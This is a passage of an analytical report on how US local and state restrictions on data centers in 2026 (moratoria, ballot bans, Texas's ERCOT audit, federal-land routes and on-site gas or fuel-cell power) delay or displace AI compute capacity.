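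Weak projects may also be more likely to attract restrictions. A developer without a tenant or a grid connection has less to offer a council and may be less able to pay for a long dispute. Such a project would often fail even without restrictions. Miklian acknowledges that financing and grid problems can affect a project before a council acts, but his adjustments for date and size don't remove this difference between weak and strong projects.

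Another flaw probably makes the estimated effect too small. Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's moratorium does not apply outside the city. Of the 175 pairs of projects and restrictions he found, only 39 involve a county rule. The Nebius project in Independence counts as restricted even though the city exempted it, and removing that project widens the gap to 8.8 points. A moratorium may therefore have a larger effect on the projects it legally covers than the average of 7.9 points.

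Miklian also concludes that restrictions are most effective in the first six months, but his main comparison doesn't test this because the comparison group includes both projects that faced a later restriction and projects that faced none.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap in project starts between counties with and without restrictions would not show how much compute the country lost. Suppose developers would have started 40 projects in counties with restrictions and 40 elsewhere. If restrictions stop eight projects and developers build eight substitutes in the other counties, the counts become 32 and 48. The gap is then 16 projects, but the national total is still 80. Miklian did not track companies to their next sites.

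### How much capacity the moratoria delay

SemiAnalysis checked individual projects to estimate how much capacity local restrictions delay. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions in September 2026, but only 1.5 GW of it faced delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause. By mid-October, the estimate of delayed capacity had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The delayed capacity was all in three projects. It was about 11 percent of the capacity in those areas and 6 percent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027.

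This is far below the 32.4 GW that Bernstein considered stranded in April. Bernstein counted all forms of local opposition, including opposition to projects that might never have been built anyway. SemiAnalysis counted only delays from moratoria, and presumably only for projects still in its forecast, so it would have left out a campus whose developer gave up after losing a rezoning vote. Both numbers can therefore be roughly right, and the capacity lost to all local refusals is probably between them.

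The three delayed projects average almost 800 MW, so one more moratorium could change the total considerably if it stopped a project of that size. The risk is greater for later years. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028, but developers have not started construction on most of it, and many of those sites still need approvals that a council or state could withhold.

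**Maine.** A state can stop projects that a town cannot, because developers need state environmental permits wherever in the state they build. The effect depends on how much developers had planned to build there. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, to ban data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. TechInsights' *The Maine Event* (2026) predicted that the ban would have little effect on national growth. The governor vetoed the bill after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers.

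SemiAnalysis estimated that under 5 MW of capacity was at stake in Maine, according to a Chinese summary on the news site Huxiu. That figure can't include the whole Jay project, which must be at least 20 MW because it needed an exemption. It may cover only capacity that SemiAnalysis expected to open soon. Either way, the Maine bill put almost no compute at risk, though it attracted national attention.

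In July 2026, New York, a state with large projects, paused state permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. The pause has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It lasts until the state completes an environmental impact study, which the governor expects to take about a year.

New York's pause on new hyperscale data centers lets developers continue if the state had already accepted their applications as complete, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The executive order also doesn't affect local permits, and it exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The legislature had passed a broader bill, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

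New York's moratorium could delay less capacity than the nearly 12 GW of grid connections that data center developers had requested in the state by May 2026. DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* counts only a little over 2 GW of committed and early-stage projects. SemiAnalysis' October estimate of 2.3 GW for the whole country excludes the Texas permit freeze but seems to include New York. If so, New York's share must be smaller than 2.3 GW, and it is delayed rather than stopped, since developers can still apply once the pause ends.

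A single town can also stop a large project. According to Uptime Institute (2026), one developer cancelled a 1 GW campus in New York when the town of East Fishkill adopted a three-year moratorium, which is longer than most developers can wait. Developers had cancelled three of eight recent proposals in the state after local opposition, and only one had won approval.

Since September, other states have frozen permits too. Texas stopped issuing state environmental permits on September 21, while also auditing requests for grid connections. On October 9, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. One state agency in Texas could delay more compute than hundreds of town councils have. Barkin and colleagues expect almost 30 percent of the capacity added in 2028 to be in Texas, so they consider a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast.

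### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and chose the more restrictive option in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. The 40 restrictive results differ widely in legal effect.

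| Result | Measures | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a full or partial ban | 17 | Prohibits all data centers, or most or large ones, in that community |
| Voters approved a moratorium | 3 | Stops new development for six months |
| Voters approved zoning rules, voter-approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 | Adds conditions or further votes |
| Voters rejected a rezoning, a land-use permission or negotiating terms | 6 | Denies approval or support for a particular site or project |
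| Voters answered an advisory question | 9 | None |

Miklian counts 42 questions and no exceptions. He included only questions specifically about data centers, which probably explains why Harwood is missing. His restrictive results include one more binding measure and one more advisory question than Bonatesta's. That would account for the totals, but he found the questions in eight states instead of ten, so the two lists must also differ in other ways.

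For frontier AI, the partial bans work like full ones. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four communities there that banned data centers using more than 25 MW. A frontier campus can be 40 times that size or more.

Some of the approval requirements also have low thresholds. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on any development costing over $450 million at one former industrial site. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which includes chips, $450 million would cover only about 12 MW. If chips don't count toward the threshold, it would cover 45 MW at the $10 billion per gigawatt typical of leased campuses.

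The six rejected proposals affect particular developments most directly. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, turned down four rezonings that would have allowed data centers on residential land. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the permitted uses of one area. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the terms guiding the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX, but that vote does not by itself ban the project.

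Miklian found that support for the restrictive side in these votes ranged from 60 to 88 percent, with a median of 77 percent. Of the 41 questions he could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 32 were in places that had voted Republican. But these places are not a random sample of the country. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by September, so votes mostly took place where opponents had already organized.

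A local ban also applies only within town limits, so a developer refused by one Ohio town can still apply to another. Opponents tried to prevent this with a state constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW statewide, but they failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures by July. They now hope to put it on the ballot in November 2027.

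## Moving to another county, another state or federal land

A developer that is refused a site can try the next town, leave the state or look for land that no town controls. How much a refusal reduces compute depends on how often developers find a substitute site and how long the move takes.

### What can move and what can't

A company can put a training campus almost anywhere with enough land, power and fiber, because no user is waiting while a model trains. Data centers that answer users' requests can also be far away. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a data center 2,000 kilometers farther from its users adds about 20 milliseconds to each round trip, while a chatbot may spend several seconds writing an answer. A company denied permission to build in Ohio could therefore serve the same customers from Texas.

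A developer's commitments to one location are harder to move. ERCOT (2026) lists many of them in a presentation on how it checks whether planned Texas campuses are real. Depending on the type of project, the developer must show that it controls the land, attest that it has ordered equipment with delivery times of 18 months or more, sign binding contracts with a builder and a substation contractor, and post financial security.

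A developer that moves to a new site can bring its chips, which fit any building with suitable power and cooling, and can often reuse generators and transformers if the electrical design is similar. It cannot transfer its place in the queue for a grid connection, because the utility studied the effect of that load at one point on its network. It may also lose what it has paid toward a new substation. Electricians will travel to a large project, but the best ones may already have work at another campus. Permanent staff are a smaller obstacle because a finished data center employs few people.

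A refusal is therefore most costly after the developer has arranged power, because it may have to start again with a different utility.

### Where the refused projects went

Sometimes the developer stays at the original site. In June 2025, Pima County, Arizona, rezoned 290 acres outside Tucson for a campus called Project Blue and agreed to sell the land to the developer Beale Infrastructure. The sale depended on the city annexing the site, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Beale needed the city council's approval for cooling water and an 18-mile pipeline to deliver it. In August the council unanimously rejected the annexation.

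By the end of that month, Beale was seeking a power agreement for the same site. Andrés Cano, a county supervisor, complained that the filing was "designed to bypass our community's will," AZ Luminaria (2025) reported. Beale then waived the annexation condition, which it said was meant to protect the buyer, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). It also agreed with the county to use air cooling, AZBEX reports. The supervisors narrowly approved the agreement, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*. Beale promised the community $15 million, or 0.4 percent of the project's $3.6 billion price. In December 2025, Beale expected to break ground the following month and open in 2027.

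The city's refusal probably changed the cooling system, but the campus did not move. The effect on compute should be small. Air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, which leaves slightly less of the site's power for chips.

A case in Racine County, Wisconsin, is harder to classify. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped plans for a 244-acre campus in the village of Caledonia before the village board voted on the rezoning. In a statement, the county promised to help Microsoft find another site in Caledonia or elsewhere in the county (FOX6 News, *Data center in Caledonia; Microsoft shuts down plans to build*). Three months later, Microsoft won approval for 15 more buildings beside its existing campus in nearby Mount Pleasant (Oladimeji, 2026, *Microsoft Given Greenlight for 15 More Data Center Buildings in Mount Pleasant*). Nine of them would cover almost 580,000 square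 feet each.

Those 15 buildings may have room for everything Microsoft had planned in Caledonia. But Urban Milwaukee reports that Microsoft said the withdrawal didn't affect its developments in Mount Pleasant, so it may have intended to expand there anyway, in which case the buildings aren't a replacement for the Caledonia project.

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, has no known successor. It would have put 37 data centers on 2,100 acres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). The developers lost in court over the newspaper notice for a public hearing. After Compass withdrew, the other developer, QTS, dropped its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court in early July 2026 and said it would wind down the project, Tom's Hardware reports. The county rejected a second large project, Dulles Innovation South,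 the same week, according to *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital* (Wittenberg, 2026), so the rest of the county was not an obvious alternative.

The lost compute is probably much less than 37 data centers' worth. *Doomed from the start* (Lifton, 2026) argues that the Digital Gateway failed because its developers chose a poor site with unfixable infrastructure problems. If so, parts of it might never have opened anyway. QTS and Compass also build for tenants, and a tenant that wanted space in Prince William County can rent it from another developer in another state. A tracker that follows developers would not record that move.

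Other developers have offered to build less on the same site. In Utah, the developer of the Stratos project halved its plans after protests in Box Elder County, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The original site was almost three times the size of Manhattan, so the developer probably wouldn't have filled it. But in August 2026, supervisors in Pinal County, Arizona, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for the La Osa project even though the developer had offered to cut it by 80 percent, the law firm Holland & Hart reports.

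### Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. It put a gas power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so the chips and the generators have different state environmental regulators.

Images from February show turbines running in Southaven in defiance of federal rules (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). Regulators' emails later showed that xAI had installed 59 turbines without permits, twice as many as it had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). At the end of July, the company agreed with Mississippi's environmental agency to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines there (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).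 In November, most of its generators near Memphis were still on the Mississippi side (Loynds, 2026, *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem*).

The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, writes in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that a data center project moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. It cites a January 2026 news report about a $20 billion data center that xAI planned in Mississippi. But xAI kept its Memphis data centers, so the Mississippi site is an addition rather than a relocation. AI Now also mentions only "pushback" in Memphis, not a refusal.

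The case is better evidence for AI Now's other point, that a move of a few miles can leave the same people exposed. Stanciuc reports that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. These residents may breathe the exhaust but can't vote for the Mississippi officials who oversee the permits.

Splitting the project had little effect on compute because the chips stayed in Memphis. But Mississippi was only a partial refuge. Once the temporary turbines are gone, the company will need another source of power for whatever they were running.

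### How much compute a move costs

Suppose local governments refuse R gigawatts of capacity that developers would otherwise have opened. Developers rebuild a share d of it elsewhere, and each substitute opens t years later than the original would have. Over a period of H years from the original opening date, the loss in gigawatt-years is

loss = R × [(1 − d) × H + d × t]

The first term is capacity that nobody replaces, which is missing for the whole period. The second is capacity that arrives late. The formula assumes that t is no longer than H and that the substitutes are as large as the originals.

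The table uses illustrative values, with R at 10 GW throughout.

| Share rebuilt (d) | Delay (t) | Period (H) | Loss | Maximum possible loss | Part of loss due to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 years | 3 years | 18 GW-years | 30 GW-years | 67% |
| 80% | 0.5 years | 3 years | 10 GW-years | 30 GW-years | 40% |
| 50% | 1.5 years | 3 years | 22.5 GW-years | 30 GW-years | 33% |
| 100% | 1.5 years | 3 years | 15 GW-years | 30 GW-years | 100% |
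| 80% | 1.5 years | 10 years | 32 GW-years | 100 GW-years | 38% |

In the first row, developers rebuild four fifths of the refused capacity, but the country still loses 60 percent of the compute the original sites would have provided over three years. Two thirds of that loss comes from delay. Opening the substitutes six months sooner would save 4 GW-years, while rebuilding another tenth of the refused capacity would save only 1.5 GW-years. Over ten years, the projects that nobody replaces matter more, because the loss from them grows every year while the loss from delay stays the same.

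If half of the refused capacity had no realistic chance of getting built, the 18 GW-years in the first row becomes 9.

Nobody seems to have measured d. Miklian didn't follow companies to their next sites, and Data Center Watch counts a successor as a separate project. SemiAnalysis observes that hyperscalers usually move a project, which suggests that d is high for the largest companies, but smaller developers may have no other site to move to. To measure d, a researcher would have to follow both the developer and the tenant after each refusal and judge whether they would have built the next site anyway. Of the projects above, Project Blue counts as fully rebuilt if it opens, the Digital Gateway has not been rebuilt so far, and Caledonia could count either way.

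The delay, t, is also hard to measure. Tract announced a new campus near Buckeye, Arizona, three months after withdrawing its first one, but t is the difference between their opening dates, which could be much longer.

### Whether the refuges are shrinking

A refused developer needs another site, so d should fall and t should rise as more places refuse. Most American counties still had no recorded restriction in October 2026, but few of them can supply a gigawatt of power soon. Some of the states that can supply it have become less welcoming to data centers.

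Texas matters most because developers plan to build so much there. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a campus outside city limits may never need a rezoning vote. Cities can still reject projects within their limits. According to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*, San Marcos rejected a $1.5 billion campus in early 2026 after more than 100 residents spoke against it.

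Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development in 2025, while he was courting large projects. By the summer of 2026 he was losing support over data centers and new transmission lines, and one poll put him one point ahead of his challenger, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid and barred these projects from going ahead until the audit was complete. They must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water sources, and measures to protect neighbors from noise and traffic, according to the governor's office in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

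ERCOT responded by pausing final approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Figures for the affected capacity vary widely.

| Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 474 GW | All requests to connect to the ERCOT grid, about 90 percent of them from data centers |
| 200 GW | The 250 to 300 projects in the audit, most of them data centers |
| 49.8 GW | Data center demand that the audit could delay |
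| 6.6 GW | 17 projects that had finished every other ERCOT step and needed only final approval |

ERCOT officials gave the 200 GW figure in testimony, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, almost a fifth of the American pipeline. The firm also warned that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026).

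The smallest figure is the most informative for compute in 2026. If ERCOT holds all 6.6 GW from August 3 until the state's utility commission meets on December 17, the loss is at most 2.5 GW-years. The true loss must be much smaller, because 6.6 GW is the peak that these projects, which include some cryptocurrency mines, would reach over five years, and most would have started with less.

Some of the delay would have happened without Abbott's order. ERCOT had already planned a similar check of projects over the following months, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT had also found that only about 18 percent of the 290 technical models it reviewed were acceptable at first. In August, it asked the commission for an exception so that six projects totaling 2 GW could connect in early 2027, and up to 17 more, totaling 6.9 GW,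 in the second quarter. Those projects would still have to pass the audit.

The pause doesn't cover projects that already had approval, sites that supply their own power, or the parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to KWBU's *ERCOT says governor's data center audit could take months to complete* (2026). Projects between 25 and 75 MW can also continue to connect. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size, with a combined 8.8 GW. But for developers with larger projects under construction, the order disrupts signed contracts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

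Developers who move a project to Texas from another state now face a longer wait, even if the audit disqualifies few serious projects. ERCOT is studying the effect of large new users on the grid in a single batch, called Batch Zero, and developers had to submit their documents by July 24, 2026. A project that an Ohio town banned in November is too late to join. The results are due on April 9, 2027, and ERCOT said in August that it didn't yet know whether the audit would delay them. The freeze on state environmental permits that began in September adds to the wait.

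In early December the audit was still under way, with ERCOT's reports due on December 10. Texas will have a new governor by the time anyone acts on them. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Abbott in November (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In July she had gone further than Abbott by demanding a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could meet (Gina Hinojosa campaign, 2026, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*).

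The legislature meets in January 2027, the same month Hinojosa takes office, so the moratorium she asked for would have ended at about the time she could impose it. New legislation will probably matter more than the moratorium. The utility commission intends to ask the legislature for wider powers over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

Georgia, another center of construction, may also become stricter. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a statewide pause, and Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utilities for the first time since 1996. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, also supports a pause, though developers had planned to build very little there. Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline next to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending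 ERCOT audit*. The county had earlier concluded that it couldn't lawfully pause all new applications, so a developer may challenge the vote in court.

These are mostly promises and temporary pauses, not permanent closures. But simultaneous pauses are worse for developers than the same pauses spread over several years. If they reduced the share rebuilt elsewhere from 80 to 50 percent and lengthened the delay from 1.5 to 2 years, the loss in the illustrative three-year case would rise from 18 to 25 GW-years.

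### Federal land and laws that override local governments

Developers and their supporters in government have looked for ways around local refusals altogether. The main ones remove fewer approvals than their names suggest.

| Route | Status in December 2026 | What it removes | What it leaves | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department sites | Department chose four in July 2025 | Local zoning, in general | Federal lease and review, state air and water permits, power connection | Department aimed for first operation by the end of 2027 |
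| President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits | In force | Parts of federal environmental review | Zoning, state permits, power connection | Hard to separate from what companies would have built anyway |
| Federal law overriding local zoning | Not enacted | Nothing yet | Everything | None |
| West Virginia's 2025 law | In force | Local limits on large data centers | State permits, power connection | Barely enough time for a first opening |

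**Federal land.** The four Energy Department sites are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department planned to lease land there to private companies, which would pay for the data centers. A county generally can't enforce its zoning against the federal government on federal land, so its residents lose the local vote that has stopped most of the projects that were refused.

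State environmental rules can still apply to a private tenant on federal land. In *Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed California to require a permit for a private mine in a national forest. The Court assumed that states could not dictate the use of federal land, but it distinguished land-use planning from environmental regulation. A data center at Savannah River could therefore avoid a rezoning hearing but still need an air permit from South Carolina.

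Building on federal land also requires an approval that many private sites don't need. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, which can include leasing land for a data center, and opponents can sue if the study is inadequate. Even if the department met its target of opening the first data centers by the end of 2027, they would add no compute in 2026.

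Universities can give developers a similar way around local zoning. Ruddock reports that residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, are fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The university is generally exempt from local zoning, so the township has little direct control. The local utility authority's halt on new water and sewer service shows that a community can still have leverage when it can't block a project through zoning.

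Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers projects that add more than 100 MW of demand or have at least $500 million in committed investment, among others. It tells agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review, speed up wetland permits and offer federal land. That could save months on a site with wetlands or federal funding. It would not have helped Beale in Tucson, where the obstacle was the city council, or QTS in Prince William County, where it was a state court.

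**Preemption by Congress.** Federal law prevents counties from using zoning to block an interstate gas pipeline that FERC has approved, but no equivalent law exists for data centers. The best-known attempts at federal preemption have concerned state laws on AI models. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

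AI Now wants any federal data center law to prohibit agencies from overriding state, tribal and local reviews of land, water and utilities. It also supports a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A national halt would reduce compute far more than local bans that blocked the same number of sites, because developers could not move to another state. They could replace the lost sites only by expanding abroad, and the share of blocked capacity rebuilt within the United States would be close to zero until the halt ended.

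Unlike the president, a state legislature can override local zoning, because local governments get their zoning power from the state. West Virginia did this in 2025, but even a company that acted as soon as the law passed would have had little time to build and open a site by December 2026. West Virginia has also never been a major data center market, so its law opens up much less capacity than the same law would in Virginia or Georgia.

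State politicians have the most to lose by overriding residents in those larger markets. AI Now's *Bans and Moratoriums* urges states to use their authority to restrict data centers instead, since a statewide pause prevents a developer from moving to the next county.

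## Generating power on site

A developer that can't find a friendlier county may still be able to generate its own power instead of relying on the utility. This behind-the-meter power usually comes from gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells on the campus. The developer then doesn't have to wait years for new power plants and transmission lines, but it does need a gas supply and an air pollution permit, and opponents can contest both.

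### What a campus avoids

Developers use "behind-the-meter" for several arrangements. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, distinguish them by how much the campus can draw from the grid. An off-grid campus has no working connection, while others keep a small one. In one of their examples, a data center that uses 1,000 MW has 1,200 MW of generators and can import at most 250 MW. It normally needs nothing from the grid, and the utility has to plan for only the 250 MW it could import. If every generator failed, the data center would have to find another supply or cut its load by 750 MW.

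Many developers run on gas generators until the utility can connect them, then keep the generators as backup, as xAI did at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Such a campus still joins the queue for a grid connection, but it starts computing before it is connected.

On-site power also addresses a common complaint at public hearings, that households will pay for the lines and power plants a data center needs. Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, made this case for the company's Project Jupiter in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, writing that generating power independently of the local grid would ensure no effect on residents' electricity bills. This is most plausible for a campus that never connects to the grid, because a later request for a connection would reopen the dispute over who pays.

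The argument is also weaker when the power plant already exists, because electricity that goes to the data center no longer reaches other customers. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center. Holbrook and colleagues report that Texas had approved two such arrangements by then, and that both require the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes if ERCOT orders it.

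### The approvals a campus still needs

A data center that generates its own power still needs to win a zoning vote, and the vote may be harder to win because the council must accept a power plant as well.

An on-site power plant adds noise and exhaust. In July 2026, the gas turbines at a fairly small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours. The data center ran on diesel generators instead, while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. Axios reports that residents complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise, and that a local official called for new laws on generators. The reported noise was below the usual limit of 65 decibels, so generators can meet local noise limits and still draw complaints.

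The air permit depends on a plant's potential to emit, the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. For gas generators, nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon monoxide matter most. Federal rules set the main thresholds.

| Plant | What it needs | What that involves |
|---|---|---|
| Portable engine on site for under 12 months | No permit as a permanent source | Excludes all but small turbines |
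| Below every major threshold | State or county construction permit | At least 30 days of public comment |
| 250 tons a year or more of any one pollutant | Full federal review as a major source | Best available controls, air modeling and usually a year of monitoring data |
| In an area that already fails a federal air standard | A stricter review, starting at 10 to 100 tons | Strictest controls, and payment for pollution cuts elsewhere in the area |
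| 100 tons a year or more | An operating permit as well | The public can petition the federal regulator to object |

The 250-ton threshold falls to 100 tons for some industries, including gas plants that also run a steam turbine on their waste heat. In Dallas and Houston, which fail the federal ozone standard, the stricter review starts at 25 tons of NOx.

A large campus can exceed these thresholds even with clean equipment. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250 MW plant emitting 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour would release about 241 tons a year. At that emission rate, a 259 MW plant would reach the federal threshold, and a 1 GW plant would emit almost four times the threshold.

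A developer can stay below 250 tons by accepting a legal cap on fuel or operating hours, or by dividing the campus between several plants if the regulator agrees to count them separately. It can also use fuel cells, which produce far less NOx because they turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Nebius chose 328 MW of fuel cells for its first American campus with on-site power, partly because the permits would be easier to get.

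How long a permit takes depends heavily on the state. Texas authorized a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee. In Hilliard, Ohio, a 72.9 MW fuel-cell installation for Amazon needed both an air permit and a separate siting approval from the state. The city appealed the air permit, a step that can delay a plant even when the state decides on the permit.

Texas has since become less convenient for campuses that supply their own power. Its audit of grid connections doesn't cover them, but its freeze on environmental permits presumably delays any that didn't yet have an air permit.

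The campus also needs a gas supply, and a pipeline next to the site is of little use if other customers have already reserved its capacity. At the planned Nexus Hubbard campus, the air-permit application covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the developer has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

A pipeline that stays within Texas needs approval mainly from the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. But a developer building a private pipeline can't force landowners to sell, so one owner who refuses can make it change the route. Interstate pipeline companies need approval from FERC. One such company expects to deliver first gas through a 13-mile line in Louisiana 19 months after its federal filing. The line will supply the utility power plants for Meta's Hyperion campus. *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects* (Howland, 2026)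 reports that FERC proposed a simpler approval process in October, which could help later campuses.

### How much capacity depends on it

Estimates of behind-the-meter capacity range from 3 GW to 90 GW, mostly because they count projects at different stages. In two estimates cited by Axios, the research firm Cleanview counts every data center that plans to generate its own power, while the risk analysis firm Occam Edge counts only projects that would rely mainly on that power.

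| Stage | Capacity | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, at 59 data centers | About 90 GW | Cleanview, July 2026 |
| Announced, with on-site power as the main supply, at 12 projects | 10.6 GW | Occam Edge, July 2026 |
| Generating equipment on firm order | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Operating by the end of 2026 | About 3 GW of IT power | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 |

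The 75 GW is generating capacity, while the 3 GW is IT power. An off-grid campus needs more generating capacity than IT power because it also has to run cooling and keep spare generators. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each to run 1.4 GW of IT power, or at least 1.5 watts of generating capacity for every watt of IT power. The ratio at Project Jupiter is 1.9. If these two projects are typical, the equipment on order could run 40 to 50 GW of IT power, 13 to 17 times what Holbrook and colleagues expect to be operating at the end of 2026.

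Not all of this equipment has a data center to power. Some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without a site, and other turbines are for resale because the original project failed. One buyer paid 16 percent above the fixed price for someone else's delivery slot, or 46 percent more with all costs included. So the 75 GW of firm orders is good evidence that manufacturers have customers, but weaker evidence that 75 GW of compute will open.

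Still, some of the largest AI companies now depend on these generators. Microsoft signed contracts for over 5 GW of them in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Google plans 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas, and Anthropic's main campus in the state will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation.

### Whether speed is worth the price

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid campus costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. They put inference revenue at up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year, with gross margins above 90 percent. At those rates, an AI company could earn back the cost of the plant in about 20 days. If on-site power lets a campus open a year earlier, the added cost of paying twice as much for the plant would be small compared with the extra year of revenue.

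The $100 billion figure is very favorable because it assumes that every chip serves paying customers at today's prices. Chips that train new models earn nothing directly. The revenue also goes to the AI company, which may not be the one paying for the plant. OpenAI has agreed to spend over $150 billion with Oracle at the Shackelford County campus and Project Jupiter, which together have 2.7 GW of IT power. Oracle would therefore receive about $56 billion per gigawatt over the whole contract, and a $5 billion plant would cost about 9 percent of its revenue from each gigawatt.

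The argument still holds with more cautious numbers. Servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. If they lose their value evenly over five years, leaving one gigawatt of them idle for a year wastes $5.2 billion, about the price of the plant. On-site power would save much less if the company could put the chips in another building.

Critics doubt that off-grid campuses will be as quick or as reliable as their developers expect. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that on-site power is "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and that much of the planned capacity won't appear. Christian Okoye, who founded Occam Edge, compares it to the optical fiber that companies laid during the dotcom boom and never used. A campus built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

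Short outages are probably not a decisive objection to generating power on site. The American grid is available about 99.93 percent of the time on average, or about six hours of outages a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan for 99 percent availability, or 88 hours of outages a year, and others that plan for 99.9 percent, or 9 hours. At their revenue figure, losing 88 hours would cost about $1 billion a year per gigawatt, far less than opening a year late.

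A more serious risk is that a large plant will not work as designed. Thousands of chips training one model start and stop at the same time, so their power use changes abruptly. At Colossus 1, power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such jumps can wear out turbine shafts, and xAI had to install 150 MW of batteries. Fuel cells need devices called supercapacitors to absorb them. Project Jupiter might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, 28 times the largest existing installation that Holbrook and colleagues cite.

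Cost also limits who can use on-site power. A developer could once get a place in the grid queue for a few million dollars, but generators require large deposits years in advance. Lenders want to see a tenant before they pay for the deposits, and tenants want a credible schedule before they sign. A small developer that loses its grid connection usually can't build a power plant instead. The expense can strain even large companies. S&P downgraded Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of its data center spending, which includes on-site power.

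### Project Jupiter

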